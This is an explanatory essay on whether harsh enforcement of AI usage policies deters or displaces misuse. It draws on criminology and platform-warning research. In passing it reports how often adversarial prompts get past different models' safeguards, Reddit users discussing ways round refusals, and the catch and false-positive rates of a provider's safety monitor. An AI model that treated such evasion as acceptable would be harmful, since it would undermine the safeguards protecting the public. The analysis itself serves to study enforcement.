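# Does harsh enforcement of AI usage policies increase or reduce misuse?

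## How AI providers enforce their rules and how users can respond

Companies that run AI systems, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, publish usage policies that set rules for what people may use the systems for. The rules cover grave matters such as weapons design and child sexual abuse, as well as fraud, harassment, spam and attempts to get around the system's safeguards. Enforcement is everything a company does when it suspects that someone has broken these rules, from declining a single request to permanently closing an account.

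Strict enforcement of AI usage policies could reduce misuse or increase it. Users may follow the rules because they expect a penalty for breaking them, an effect criminologists call deterrence. But users who think a penalty is unfair may resent it, look for ways around it, switch providers or break the rules more than before.

Whether harsh enforcement increases or reduces misuse depends partly on what counts as misuse. Misuse is use that breaks the provider's rules and harms someone or risks harming someone. Much rule-breaking is not misuse. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, users may not create malware or use Claude from a country the company does not serve. A student in such a country who asks for homework help breaks the rules but harms nobody.

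### From a refusal to a report to the police

OpenAI's published procedure shows most of the steps. The mildest is a refusal, in which the model declines a request and nothing happens to the account. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, while still allowing neutral questions about violence for historical or educational reasons. Separate filters may also block a request or a reply. Anthropic tells its users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

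The next step is a warning, which, according to OpenAI's help page, tells the user that activity on the account may conflict with the rules. The warning does not itself suspend or close the account, but further violations may lead to restrictions or permanent closure. A user who thinks the warning is mistaken can ask for a review. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the policies of 14 American AI tools as they stood in late 2024. Only three mentioned warnings, and only five clearly set out a way to appeal short of legal action.

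A silent restriction, in which the provider limits or downgrades a user's service without saying so, falls between a warning and a suspension. OpenAI's help page doesn't list this measure, but in its February 2026 safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI disclosed that it routes some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. That same month, a paying user complained on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a post titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), that the service had suddenly slowed down and that the logs showed an older model answering. One user's logs are evidence of the switch, but they don't establish the reason for it. OpenAI describes a more open arrangement for its later GPT-5.6 models. Users see a notice when a request needs an additional safety check and may choose a faster, weaker model instead, and OpenAI says this control will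 not switch models silently. After many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, the checks may run for a time on everything the account sends.

A suspension cuts off access temporarily, and a ban closes the account permanently. OpenAI gives users a warning and a chance to correct themselves for only "some" violations. For violence, OpenAI says automated systems flag a conversation and trained staff read it in context. If they find an offence that merits a ban, the company aims to revoke access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI also notifies the police.

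These last steps are meant to be rare. OpenAI says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it typically responds with a warning or a blocked reply, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances".

### Four meanings of "harsh"

A provider can be harsh in four separate ways. Severity is how much the user loses. The threshold is how little it takes to trigger a response. Speed is how soon the penalty arrives, and whether a warning comes first. Secrecy is how little the user learns about what happened and why. A provider can be harsher in any one of these ways without changing the others, so a claim that "harsh enforcement backfires" is unclear unless it specifies the kind of harshness.

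OpenAI's bans for violence are severe and fast. However, the threshold is higher than it might seem, because a person reviews the case before the account is banned. OpenAI says most of these bans make clear to users that they have crossed a line.

OpenAI treats suspected hacking in nearly the opposite way. In *Cybersecurity checks*, it warns business customers that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger its safeguards. Customers usually lose access to the model temporarily, and they can appeal before a seven-day period ends. The threshold is low and the penalty fairly mild, but it can affect users who did nothing suspicious, because a whole organisation may lose access if it has not given each of its end users an identifier.

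The report on GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates how low such a threshold can be. OpenAI tested its monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases. The monitor caught 77.8% of the high-risk user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were high-risk. The rest were false positives, though their share could be quite different in everyday traffic. OpenAI knowingly accepted that the monitor would sometimes obstruct harmless work in order to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

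The speed of enforcement varies just as much. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a slow process for businesses that build on GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk level gets an error message and a warning email, and loses access to the model only if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. Losing access is a heavy penalty because every product the organisation has built on that model stops working, but the organisation has time beforehand to find the customer responsible.

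Unlike the other factors, secrecy can make a penalty weaker as well as harsher. A user whose requests are quietly sent to an older model loses little, because the service still works. But a penalty that nobody notices cannot deter anyone, and an innocent user cannot contest it. Secrecy presumably appeals to providers because it keeps determined attackers from learning how they were detected. Providers also keep some discretion over what they disclose. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons.

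### What users do next, and which users

A user who meets enforcement can comply, leave, evade or escalate. Users comply when they stop the forbidden activity and go on using the service. Some users who leave give the activity up, while others take it to another service or model, which is called displacement. Users evade when they keep misusing the same service by avoiding its controls, for instance under a new account. They escalate when they offend more, or more seriously, because of the penalty.

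In the second half of their study, Gao and colleagues analysed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about moderation on six AI tools. Some users welcomed the restrictions, including one who approved of the block on pornographic fakes of real people. Others discussed ways around refusals they thought were mistaken. One former user of OpenAI's image generator described getting "too many warnings for nothing", becoming afraid to try ideas, and giving up on the tool. By this user's account, the warnings deterred harmless use.

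The study cannot show how common each reaction is. People who post on Reddit about a refusal are not a random sample of those who were refused, the posts concern creative work such as stories and pictures, and the researchers collected them in October 2024. Escalation would be especially hard to detect this way, because researchers would need to know what a person did before and after the penalty.

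The likely reaction also depends on who the user is. Most discussions of enforcement run together at least three kinds of people:

- Ordinary users who stray. They cross a line through ignorance, carelessness or a bad moment, and have no settled plan to do harm.
- People who test limits. They want to see what the system will do, and the restriction itself may be part of the appeal. One ChatGPT user in the Reddit study mentioned friends who "constantly try to break it".
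- Committed offenders. They have a goal outside the service, such as stealing money or spying on someone, and the AI is one tool among several.

Committed offenders appear to be few, but they account for the most serious cases on record. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used Claude for serious abuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists cyberattacks, state surveillance, influence campaigns, weapons work and scams among them, and notes that Anthropic banned the accounts in each case. A warning email is unlikely to deter a state surveillance team, so the purpose of a ban is to slow such users down and cut off their access. For someone who strayed into a violation, a warning may be enough, and an immediate ban may create resentment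 in a customer who would have complied. A single average effect of harsher enforcement could therefore hide opposite effects in the different groups.

### Why a count of bans does not measure misuse

The most visible numbers on enforcement are totals of closed accounts. Anthropic closed 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. This increase doesn't show that misuse of Claude grew tenfold or that enforcement became ten times as effective.

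More users will produce more bans even if the proportion who misuse the service stays the same. The total also depends on what counts as grounds for a ban. In February 2025, Anthropic's transparency page listed only breaches of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025). By July 2026, *System Trust and Reporting* also listed breaches of the company's terms of service and its policy on supported regions, and Anthropic's help page on appeals gives "account creation from an unsupported location" as a separate reason for a ban. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so the 11.4 million could include many people banned only because of where they live.

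Fake accounts also inflate the total number of bans. One spammer with a script can open a thousand accounts, and closing them adds a thousand bans. A banned user who comes back under a new name and gets caught again counts twice. This makes the total especially hard to use as a test of harsh enforcement. Bans will rise if stricter rules drive people to open second accounts and fall if the same people get better at hiding, but neither change shows how much harm they did.

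Better detection also raises counts. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, and described its method as matching uploads against known material. A year later it made 15,079 reports, of which 2,018 came from a classifier that detects previously uncatalogued material. The units differ slightly (pieces of content, then reports), and the classifier explains only part of the rise. But matching alone would have missed the material in those 2,018 reports, so the earlier figures would not have included such offences.

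To measure misuse, researchers would need to estimate something closer to how often harmful requests succeed. They would need to use the same method over time and a sample that does not depend on the provider's own flags.

### Misuse on one service and misuse in total

Even a perfect measure of misuse on Claude or ChatGPT would not show whether enforcement reduces total misuse, because a provider sees only what happens on its own service. The public has an interest in the total, which includes misuse on other services and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the risk of a provider banning them. Misuse falls on the original service and overall if a banned user stops, but if the user moves elsewhere, the total may not fall.

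Misuse may even rise if banned users move to other services, because attempts at misuse succeed much more often on some services than on others. In an audit of AI models, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that adversarial attempts to draw out harmful content succeeded 2% of the time against Anthropic's model and 62% of the time against Google's Gemini. Suppose that bans prevent a hundred such attempts on the stricter model, about two of which would have succeeded. If four of the hundred reappear on the weaker model, the expected number of successes is about two and a half, so even a small shift between services could cancel a strict provider's gains. This example is only illustrative, since the audit's rates may not hold for other kinds of harm, and consumer apps can be safer than the models underneath them, as the Centre found with ChatGPT.

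### The missing experiment

The direct way to find out whether harsh enforcement increases or reduces misuse would be to give similar violators different penalties at random, then track what they do on and off the service. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that varies the harshness of an AI provider's enforcement and measures later misuse. Providers could run the on-service part of such an experiment with data they already hold, but following people after they leave would be much harder.

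The closest studies do not test whether harsh enforcement affects AI misuse. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that warns people about risks while they use ChatGPT or Claude, but the warnings are meant to protect the user and carry no penalty. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers recruited 2,800 people and varied the banner above a conversation with a chatbot that took the user's side in a personal dispute. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. This is a reason for some caution about warnings generally, but the participants had broken no rule. In *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues did study rule-breakers, in an experiment with 893 participants. They invited people who had posted toxic comments in seven large Reddit communities to talk with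 a chatbot. The chatbot was a proposed remedy for misconduct on Reddit, so the experiment did not address misuse of AI.

The case for or against harsh enforcement by AI providers therefore rests on evidence from nearby fields, chiefly criminology and research on online platforms. There is a lot of this evidence, some of it very good, but it needs to be applied to AI with some care. Unlike a driver who resents a speeding fine, someone banned from one chatbot can often switch to another within minutes.

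## The threat of punishment: likelihood, severity and speed

In the eighteenth century, the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that a moderate but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one. The economist Gary Becker set out the modern version of the problem in 1968. Researchers have since tested how offenders respond to the likelihood of a penalty, its severity and, less often, its speed.

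### When an offence is worth the risk

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 essay, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everybody else but face different benefits and costs. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the rule reduces to a comparison:

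offend if B > p × C

B is the benefit of the offence, p is the chance of a penalty, and C is how much that particular person would lose from the penalty.

Consider two users who would each gain 20 from the same forbidden request. One has a throwaway free account and would lose only 2 if the provider closed it. The other has had a paid account for years, full of saved work, and would lose 200. The expected cost of a ban, p × C, is very different for the two of them:

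| Chance of a ban (p) | Free account (C = 2) | Paid account (C = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 200 |

The free user gains 20 and loses only 2 if banned, so even a certain ban doesn't deter them. The paid user breaks even when the chance of a ban, p, is 0.1, and has reason to hold back when it is higher. Becker similarly pointed out that a prison sentence of a given length costs more to someone who could earn more outside.

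The threat of a ban therefore most strongly deters the users with the most to lose, who are not necessarily the ones who do the most harm. A long-standing customer may give up a borderline request that a scammer with a day-old account would send. Harsher penalties don't solve this problem, because closing an account is already about the heaviest penalty a provider can impose, apart from a report to the police. A banned user loses no more than the value of the account or the money and effort needed to replace it, whichever is smaller.

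### Why likelihood and severity are not interchangeable

In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling C. A 10% chance of losing 200 and a 50% chance of losing 40 both have an expected loss of 20. Becker saw that if offenders cared only about the product of p and C, a government could save money by letting p fall almost to zero and raising C to compensate, because catching people requires police and courts, while a heavier penalty for the few who are caught may cost little extra. An AI company could reason in the same way, reviewing few accounts and imposing harsh bans on the violators it catches.

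Judges and others with experience of the courts told a different story, according to Becker: offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment. He explained this by attitudes to risk. He wrote the expected utility of an offence, meaning the satisfaction a person can expect from it on average, as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, and U gives the satisfaction from each level of income. A 1% rise in p lowers EU by more than a 1% rise in f if the average slope of U between Y − f and Y is steeper than its slope at Y − f. This happens when each extra unit of income adds more satisfaction than the one before, which is how economists define a preference for risk. Such a person would rather face the 10% chance of losing 200 than the 50% chance of losing 40, so the likelier, milder penalty is the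 better deterrent.

One reason longer sentences deter so poorly is that many offenders don't know what the penalties are, according to a research summary from the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice. Similarly, few chatbot users are likely to know which violations lead to a warning and which lead to a ban.

### Risk as the offender sees it

Deterrence depends on how likely offenders think they are to be caught. Tyler (2024) notes that researchers who compare crime rates across states often assume people weigh risks rationally but do not measure how people judge those risks. Other researchers ask individuals how likely they think they are to get caught, then test whether the answers predict their behavior.

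Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran used this approach to study how experience changes the estimate. Their data came from a project that, according to the Chronicle of Social Change's *Deterrence Research is a Selling Point for Juvenile Justice Community Programs*, followed about 1,300 young people in and around Phoenix and Philadelphia for seven years after they were convicted of serious offences. Schubert and Mulvey's *On Deterrence* reports that the offenders raised their estimate of the risk by an average of about 5% per arrest. Reclaiming Futures' *Deterrence*, another summary of the work, adds that they lowered it when they offended and nothing happened. Very experienced offenders eventually stopped adjusting their estimates.

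A calculation shows why experience might have this effect. Suppose a user has broken a rule five times and the provider has responded once, so the user estimates p at 1 in 5, or 20%. The estimate rises to 2 in 6, or 33%, if the provider responds to the sixth violation, and falls to 1 in 6, or 17%, if it doesn't. A user with fifty violations and ten responses also starts at 20%, but one more response raises the estimate only to 11 in 51, just under 22%.

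For AI providers, this suggests that silent restrictions can encourage further violations. A user who doesn't notice the restriction will assume the violation went undetected and will think the next one safer. The evidence also suggests that a provider's first few responses to a new user matter most.

However, a punishment may change the perceived risk only of similar offences. In Anwar and Loughran's data, an arrest for a violent offence changed the perceived risk of violent offences but not of offences committed for money, and vice versa. If AI users think in the same way, suspending someone for writing malware would do little to discourage them from harassing people. The effect also varies between people, which is why Thomas, Loughran and Piquero extended the model in *Do individual characteristics explain variation in sanction risk updating* to look for individual differences.

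People also tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, which can help enforcement. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), drawing on work by Steven Durlauf and Daniel Nagin, explains that when people think detection is very unlikely, even a small rise in the perceived risk can have a large effect. A provider that publicises its enforcement might therefore deter some users it would not have detected.

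### What studies of police and prisons found

The best-known statement of the evidence is *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a guide for policymakers from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice. It calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment. The guide is based on a 2013 review by the criminologist Nagin. *Deterrence*, his later restatement of his conclusions, clarifies that "certainty" here means the chance that the police catch an offender. The evidence does not show that imprisoning a larger share of the people they catch would deter anyone.

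Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Three of them found no deterrent effect:

- In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors moved gun cases involving people with a felony record to the federal courts, where sentences were much longer. Raphael and Ludwig compared Richmond's gun homicides with those of similar cities and found no sign that the threat had worked.
- In Florida, Lee and McCrary looked for a drop in offending at 18, when young people come under the harsher adult courts. The drop was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.
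- Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young Americans. On reaching the age of adult responsibility, young men thought a jail term for car theft about 5 percentage points more likely, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests among people with two serious convictions, for whom a third could mean 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok found that their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the threat of even a short jail term led people to pay when jail was imminent and close to certain.

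Nagin concludes that increasing the severity of punishment has diminishing returns. A penalty has to be severe enough to deter people, and the first few days in jail may be enough, but adding years to an already long sentence deters few more.

The evidence on likelihood comes mostly from policing. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar locations. A review of nine studies of such patrols found significant reductions in seven. Nagin attributes most of this to police presence, which makes a crime look too risky to attempt, rather than to arrests. Studies of faster responses to emergency calls, for example, found that they did not help police catch more offenders, perhaps because most people call long after the offender has left.

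California's 20% reduction is larger than the one in Minneapolis, so these numbers don't support "vastly more powerful". The sentencing and patrol studies also looked at different offenders and offences, and changed the threat by amounts that are hard to compare. The case for likelihood rests more on cost and consistency. California obtained its reduction by threatening people with decades in prison, at a cost that probably far exceeded the benefits, whereas the policing studies repeatedly found reductions without longer sentences. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economics research, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) judge the evidence for deterrence to be mixed overall, but find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

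Another difficulty is that visible policing works best against crimes that happen in public. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire police force of occupied Denmark. Robbery rose sharply, but offences such as fraud were less affected. Much AI misuse is more like fraud than robbery.

### Quick, certain and mild: the HOPE trials

Speed has received less attention than likelihood or severity, and even in theory its effect is unclear. Nagin notes that most people would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing jail may want to get it over with. The most prominent tests of quick punishment involve a programme in Hawaii called HOPE, which combined speed with near-certain detection and mild penalties. These tests can show whether the combination works but can't isolate the effect of speed.

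HOPE began in 2004 for people on probation, who serve a sentence in the community under supervision. On ordinary probation, officers often let violations pass until there were enough to send the person to prison, sometimes for years. Under HOPE, a judge first warned participants in open court that every violation would have a consequence. Participants then took random drug tests about six times a month, rather than once a month as on ordinary probation. A failed or missed test led to a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically a few days in jail. Repeat violations led to longer jail stays, and participants who kept failing tests had to enter drug treatment.

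*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reported large early falls in drug use and missed appointments. Participants spent about as many days in jail for probation violations as people on ordinary probation, in shorter and more frequent stays, but only about a third as many days in prison. Judges at first varied in how long they jailed people for a first violation, but their sentences became more alike as they learned that longer stays were no more effective.

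By 2015, courts in 28 states had adopted HOPE or something similar. The US government meanwhile paid for a much larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews policy trials, compared it with the Hawaii experiment, and Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, gave the full results. In both trials, researchers assigned people at random to HOPE or to ordinary probation:

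| | Hawaii | Four-site replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 503 | 1,504 |
| Follow-up | 12 months | 21 months |
| Rearrested, HOPE | 21% | 40% |
| Rearrested, ordinary probation | 47% | 44% |
| Probation revoked, HOPE | 7% | 25% |
| Probation revoked, ordinary probation | 15% | 22% |

The replication's small difference in rearrests could easily have arisen by chance. New convictions were also similar, at 28% under HOPE and 26% under ordinary probation. HOPE participants spent more days in jail on average (47 against 33), and the programme cost more. An editorial in the journal *Criminology & Public Policy*, *Project HOPE* (2016), reports that a separate randomised trial in Delaware didn't find HOPE better than ordinary probation either.

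HOPE did change the behaviour it monitored most closely. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that 30% of HOPE participants missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44% of the others. Fewer HOPE participants failed to pay fees and fines, and they did better on drug tests that researchers gave at follow-up interviews, though only 149 people took one at 12 months. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations, rates the programme "Ineffective", but its reading list includes a 2020 article by Keith Humphreys and Beau Kilmer that reconsiders whether the replication failed.

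For AI, this distinction between monitored behaviour and new crime means that quick, mild penalties could reduce the violations a provider can see without reducing the harm its users do elsewhere.

### Why the replication disappointed

The four sites followed the model fairly closely, so poor execution is an unlikely explanation. A better one is that the programme raised the actual chance of detection far more than the perceived chance. HOPE participants took 26,991 drug tests, compared with 4,942 in the other group. But in interviews by Lattimore and colleagues, both groups had a strong sense that their probation officer would find out about violations and have them arrested, so extra testing could do little to increase the risk they perceived.

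Many participants also didn't behave as the formula assumes. In longer interviews, most HOPE participants said they thought little about possible punishment, and some didn't much care about it. The researchers suspected that HOPE worked worst for people in the middle of a criminal career. These participants were used to prison and had little in their lives that a few days in jail could disrupt. Their C in the formula was low, like that of the user with a throwaway account. The interviews were limited and may not represent all participants, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

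The results also depend on the comparison group. In two of the four sites, ordinary probation rarely ended in revocation, so HOPE had little room to reduce revocations. In one site, probation officers also imposed short jail stays without HOPE. Hawaii may have been unusual too. Hawken and Kleiman had warned that its probation officers were especially well trained and that a less skilfully run programme might not do as well. Chance could also have exaggerated the original result. In a longer Hawaii follow-up, 42% of the HOPE group and 47% of the comparison group faced a new charge, a difference that was not statistically significant. But about 35% of the comparison group had moved into HOPE by then, so the study may have understated the programme's effect.

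### What carries over to AI accounts

AI providers can detect and respond to violations far more easily than a court can. Hawaii's programme needed judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and sheriff's deputies on short notice, and it had to start with 35 people so that it could respond to every violation. A provider's software can check every request and respond within seconds. If the Hawaiian judges' experience applies to AI, the first response doesn't have to be severe, and a warning or brief restriction might work as well as a ban.

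However, detection does not always lead to a penalty. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a product of several probabilities, from getting caught to receiving a sentence. Suppose a monitor flags 78% of dangerous requests, about the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex on difficult test cases, but only one flag in ten leads to a ban. The chance of a ban is then 7.8%, and the paid user in the earlier example would still send the request. The provider could double that chance by acting on two flags in ten, without improving its monitor.

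False positives limit how far a provider can push this. A drug test is fairly accurate, and participants in Hawaii who denied using drugs could have the result checked. AI monitors make many more mistakes. If users who obey the rules also face a chance q of losing their accounts, obeying is no longer free of risk, and the rule becomes

offend if B > (p − q) × C

With p at 0.15, the paid user faces an expected cost of 30 and is deterred. If q is 0.06, the extra cost of offending falls to 18, which is less than the benefit of 20, so the user is no longer deterred. A provider that lowers its threshold raises both p and q, so it could ban more people but deter fewer.

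Criminal penalties and chatbot bans differ most in how much they hurt the person punished. People who are arrested can lose their job and the respect of their family, and Nagin thinks these informal consequences may be far worse than the legal penalty. They may be one reason why the chance of arrest deters so well. A chatbot ban, by contrast, is usually private. It is also easier to escape. Officers would look for any HOPE participant who failed to appear, whereas a banned user can often open a new account or choose another service. The finding that likelihood matters more than severity depends on the penalty hurting, and for many AI accounts a ban does not hurt.

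A refusal works differently from a ban because it takes away the benefit of the offence. Suppose that each time the provider detects a forbidden request, it blocks the answer and closes the account. The user now offends only if (1 − p) × B > p × C. For the free user with B = 20 and C = 2, trying stops being worthwhile once the provider catches more than about 91% of attempts. At 80% it is still worthwhile, with an expected gain of 4 and an expected loss of 1.6. For the paid user, the threshold only falls from 10% to about 9%. Reliable blocking can therefore discourage people whom no ban would deter, but the provider has to catch nearly every attempt.

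## Warnings and graduated penalties

A warning takes nothing away from the person who receives it. It leaves the benefit of an offence and the severity of the penalty in Becker's comparison unchanged, so it can change behaviour only by changing what the person knows, expects or stops to think about.

### What a warning can change

The simplest effect of a warning is to tell people that a rule exists, or that it covers what they have just done. This can help users who broke a rule by accident, and there may be many of them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, surveyed users who started a short course after breaking a rule, and nearly half of those who answered on Facebook said they hadn't known the rule. Some may have been making an excuse, and people who start such a course are probably more cooperative than most. Over 35% said instead that Meta had misunderstood their post. Explaining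 the rule again does little for these users, who need a way to contest the decision.

A warning can also make a penalty seem more likely by showing users that the provider is watching. This can deter people who know the rule but assumed nobody would notice, provided they would mind the penalty. The user with the throwaway account had reason to break the rules even when a ban was certain, so a warning shouldn't deter that user either.

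Most warnings do both of these things. They also interrupt people, which gives them a moment to reconsider. Experiments can therefore show that a warning worked without showing which of these effects was responsible.

### Warnings to intruders and to people seeking illegal material

People who are already committing a crime are the least promising audience for a warning. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for hackers to attack. Only some of the computers displayed a warning banner once an intruder had got in. They recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in another. The banner shortened intrusions but did not reduce their number or make intruders leave at once. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders carry on but do less.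 The effect on repeat intrusions was weaker on high-bandwidth computers, which are presumably worth more to an intruder.

Warnings turned back many more people who had not yet done anything illegal. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) built a bodybuilding website with a fake advertisement for a pornography site featuring women just over the legal age, which served as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. They randomly assigned 419 people who clicked on the advertisement either to go straight to the site's entrance page or to see one of four warnings first.

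CrimeSolutions reports that 73% of participants who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 48% of those who read that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest. A warning that police can trace visitors worked almost as well, while warnings about harm to the viewer or to the women had weaker effects. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) ran a similar trial with 528 participants, using as bait a site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Without a warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

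These effects are large, but the researchers measured only one click on one site. A man who turned back could have found something similar elsewhere a minute later. The threat of the police was not essential either. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) reports a later trial with 474 participants, in which some of the messages pointed to confidential help instead. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM Intervention* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a comparable rate of turning back.

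Large services have since tested warnings on real searches for child sexual abuse material. Google already filtered the results of these searches and showed a notice that mostly explained how to report the material. In February 2025 it switched to a notice that stressed the consequences and offered help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search and Promoting Help-Seeking* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that received the new notice with five where Google showed no notice before or after the switch. The new notice lowered the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points. Because it replaced an existing warning, the effect of adding a warning where there was none could be larger.

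Pornhub's figures are more striking but harder to interpret. Of 2.8 million UK users who saw its warning and a chatbot offering help, 82% did not search for such material again in the same session, but we don't know how many of them would have stopped anyway.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, where users are very hard to trace. Ahmia blocked more than 3 million searches in 140 days and showed a warning each time. Halfway through, it replaced its standard message with a redesigned page and a rotating set of new messages. The share of warnings that led to a click for help rose from 8.7% to 15.7%, but the rate of forbidden searches did not detectably change. Because people saw a warning in both halves, the experiment does not show that warnings fail to deter on the dark web. The researchers note that threats about the police are less credible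 there. An AI provider usually knows more about its users than Ahmia does, so its threats should be easier to believe.

### Adverts compared with court sentences and takedowns

Police have tried warnings, prosecutions and shutdowns against the same offence, buying denial-of-service attacks, so the three approaches can be roughly compared. These attacks flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell them for as little as $10 to $20 a month, and many of the targets are people playing online games.

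From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts warned that these attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American targets before and during the campaign. In 2017 attacks were rising in both countries, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. During the campaign the US slope rose to 6.8, while the UK slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on British targets stayed flat until August, about two months after the adverts stopped, and then rose sharply.

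The researchers also looked for sudden drops in attacks worldwide and matched them to police actions and other events:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, an online forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police shut down the booter Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
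| US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, alongside other actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

Court sentences were less reliable than the table suggests. At least four other sentencings in the same period had no matching drop, and Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases had no consistent effect. Shutting down a single booter brought a short dip, and one of the services the FBI closed returned under a similar name by March. The Webstresser operation also appears to have provoked reprisals. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled for four weeks.

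The adverts seem to have worked for longer than most of these actions, at little cost and without punishing anyone. It probably helped that they reached people who were still looking for a service. But this was one campaign in one country, and the researchers counted attacks by the victim's location, assuming that people mostly attack others in their own country. The vDOS sentencing just before the adverts began may also have helped at first, though the drop that followed it lasted only about three weeks in Britain.

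The closest equivalent for AI providers would be a notice that appears when a request starts to look like a violation, before the user has done anything that deserves a penalty.

### Warnings on social media

Twitter tested a prompt that carried no threat. When software classified a reply as offensive, Twitter asked the user whether they wanted to review it before posting. They could edit it, delete it or send it anyway. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) randomly assigned 219,052 users to see such prompts or not for six weeks. Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, while their total number of replies did not fall.

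The prompt carried no threat, so the most likely explanation for its effect is that it interrupted people who were posting in anger. Repeat offenders were about as likely as one-time offenders to edit or delete their first flagged reply. But the effect faded with repeated prompts. Users deleted 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one.

Warnings from strangers also had a modest effect. *Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) studied 4,327 Twitter users who regularly used hateful language and were followers of 27 recently suspended accounts. The researchers set up small accounts and used them to send most of these users one of six public warnings that they too could lose their accounts. The rest received no warning. Over the next week, the hateful share of warned users' tweets fell from about 7% by 0.7 percentage points, or roughly a tenth.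 In a press release, the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics puts the reduction at 15% to 20% for the most politely worded warning, and says the effect had disappeared a month later.

Fear of losing the account does not seem to explain this result, because warnings that stressed what users would lose if suspended did not work best, and users with many followers did not respond most. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may instead have made people more attentive to their language. None of the messages made users more hateful, but the researchers caution that an official warning from a powerful company might provoke a different reaction.

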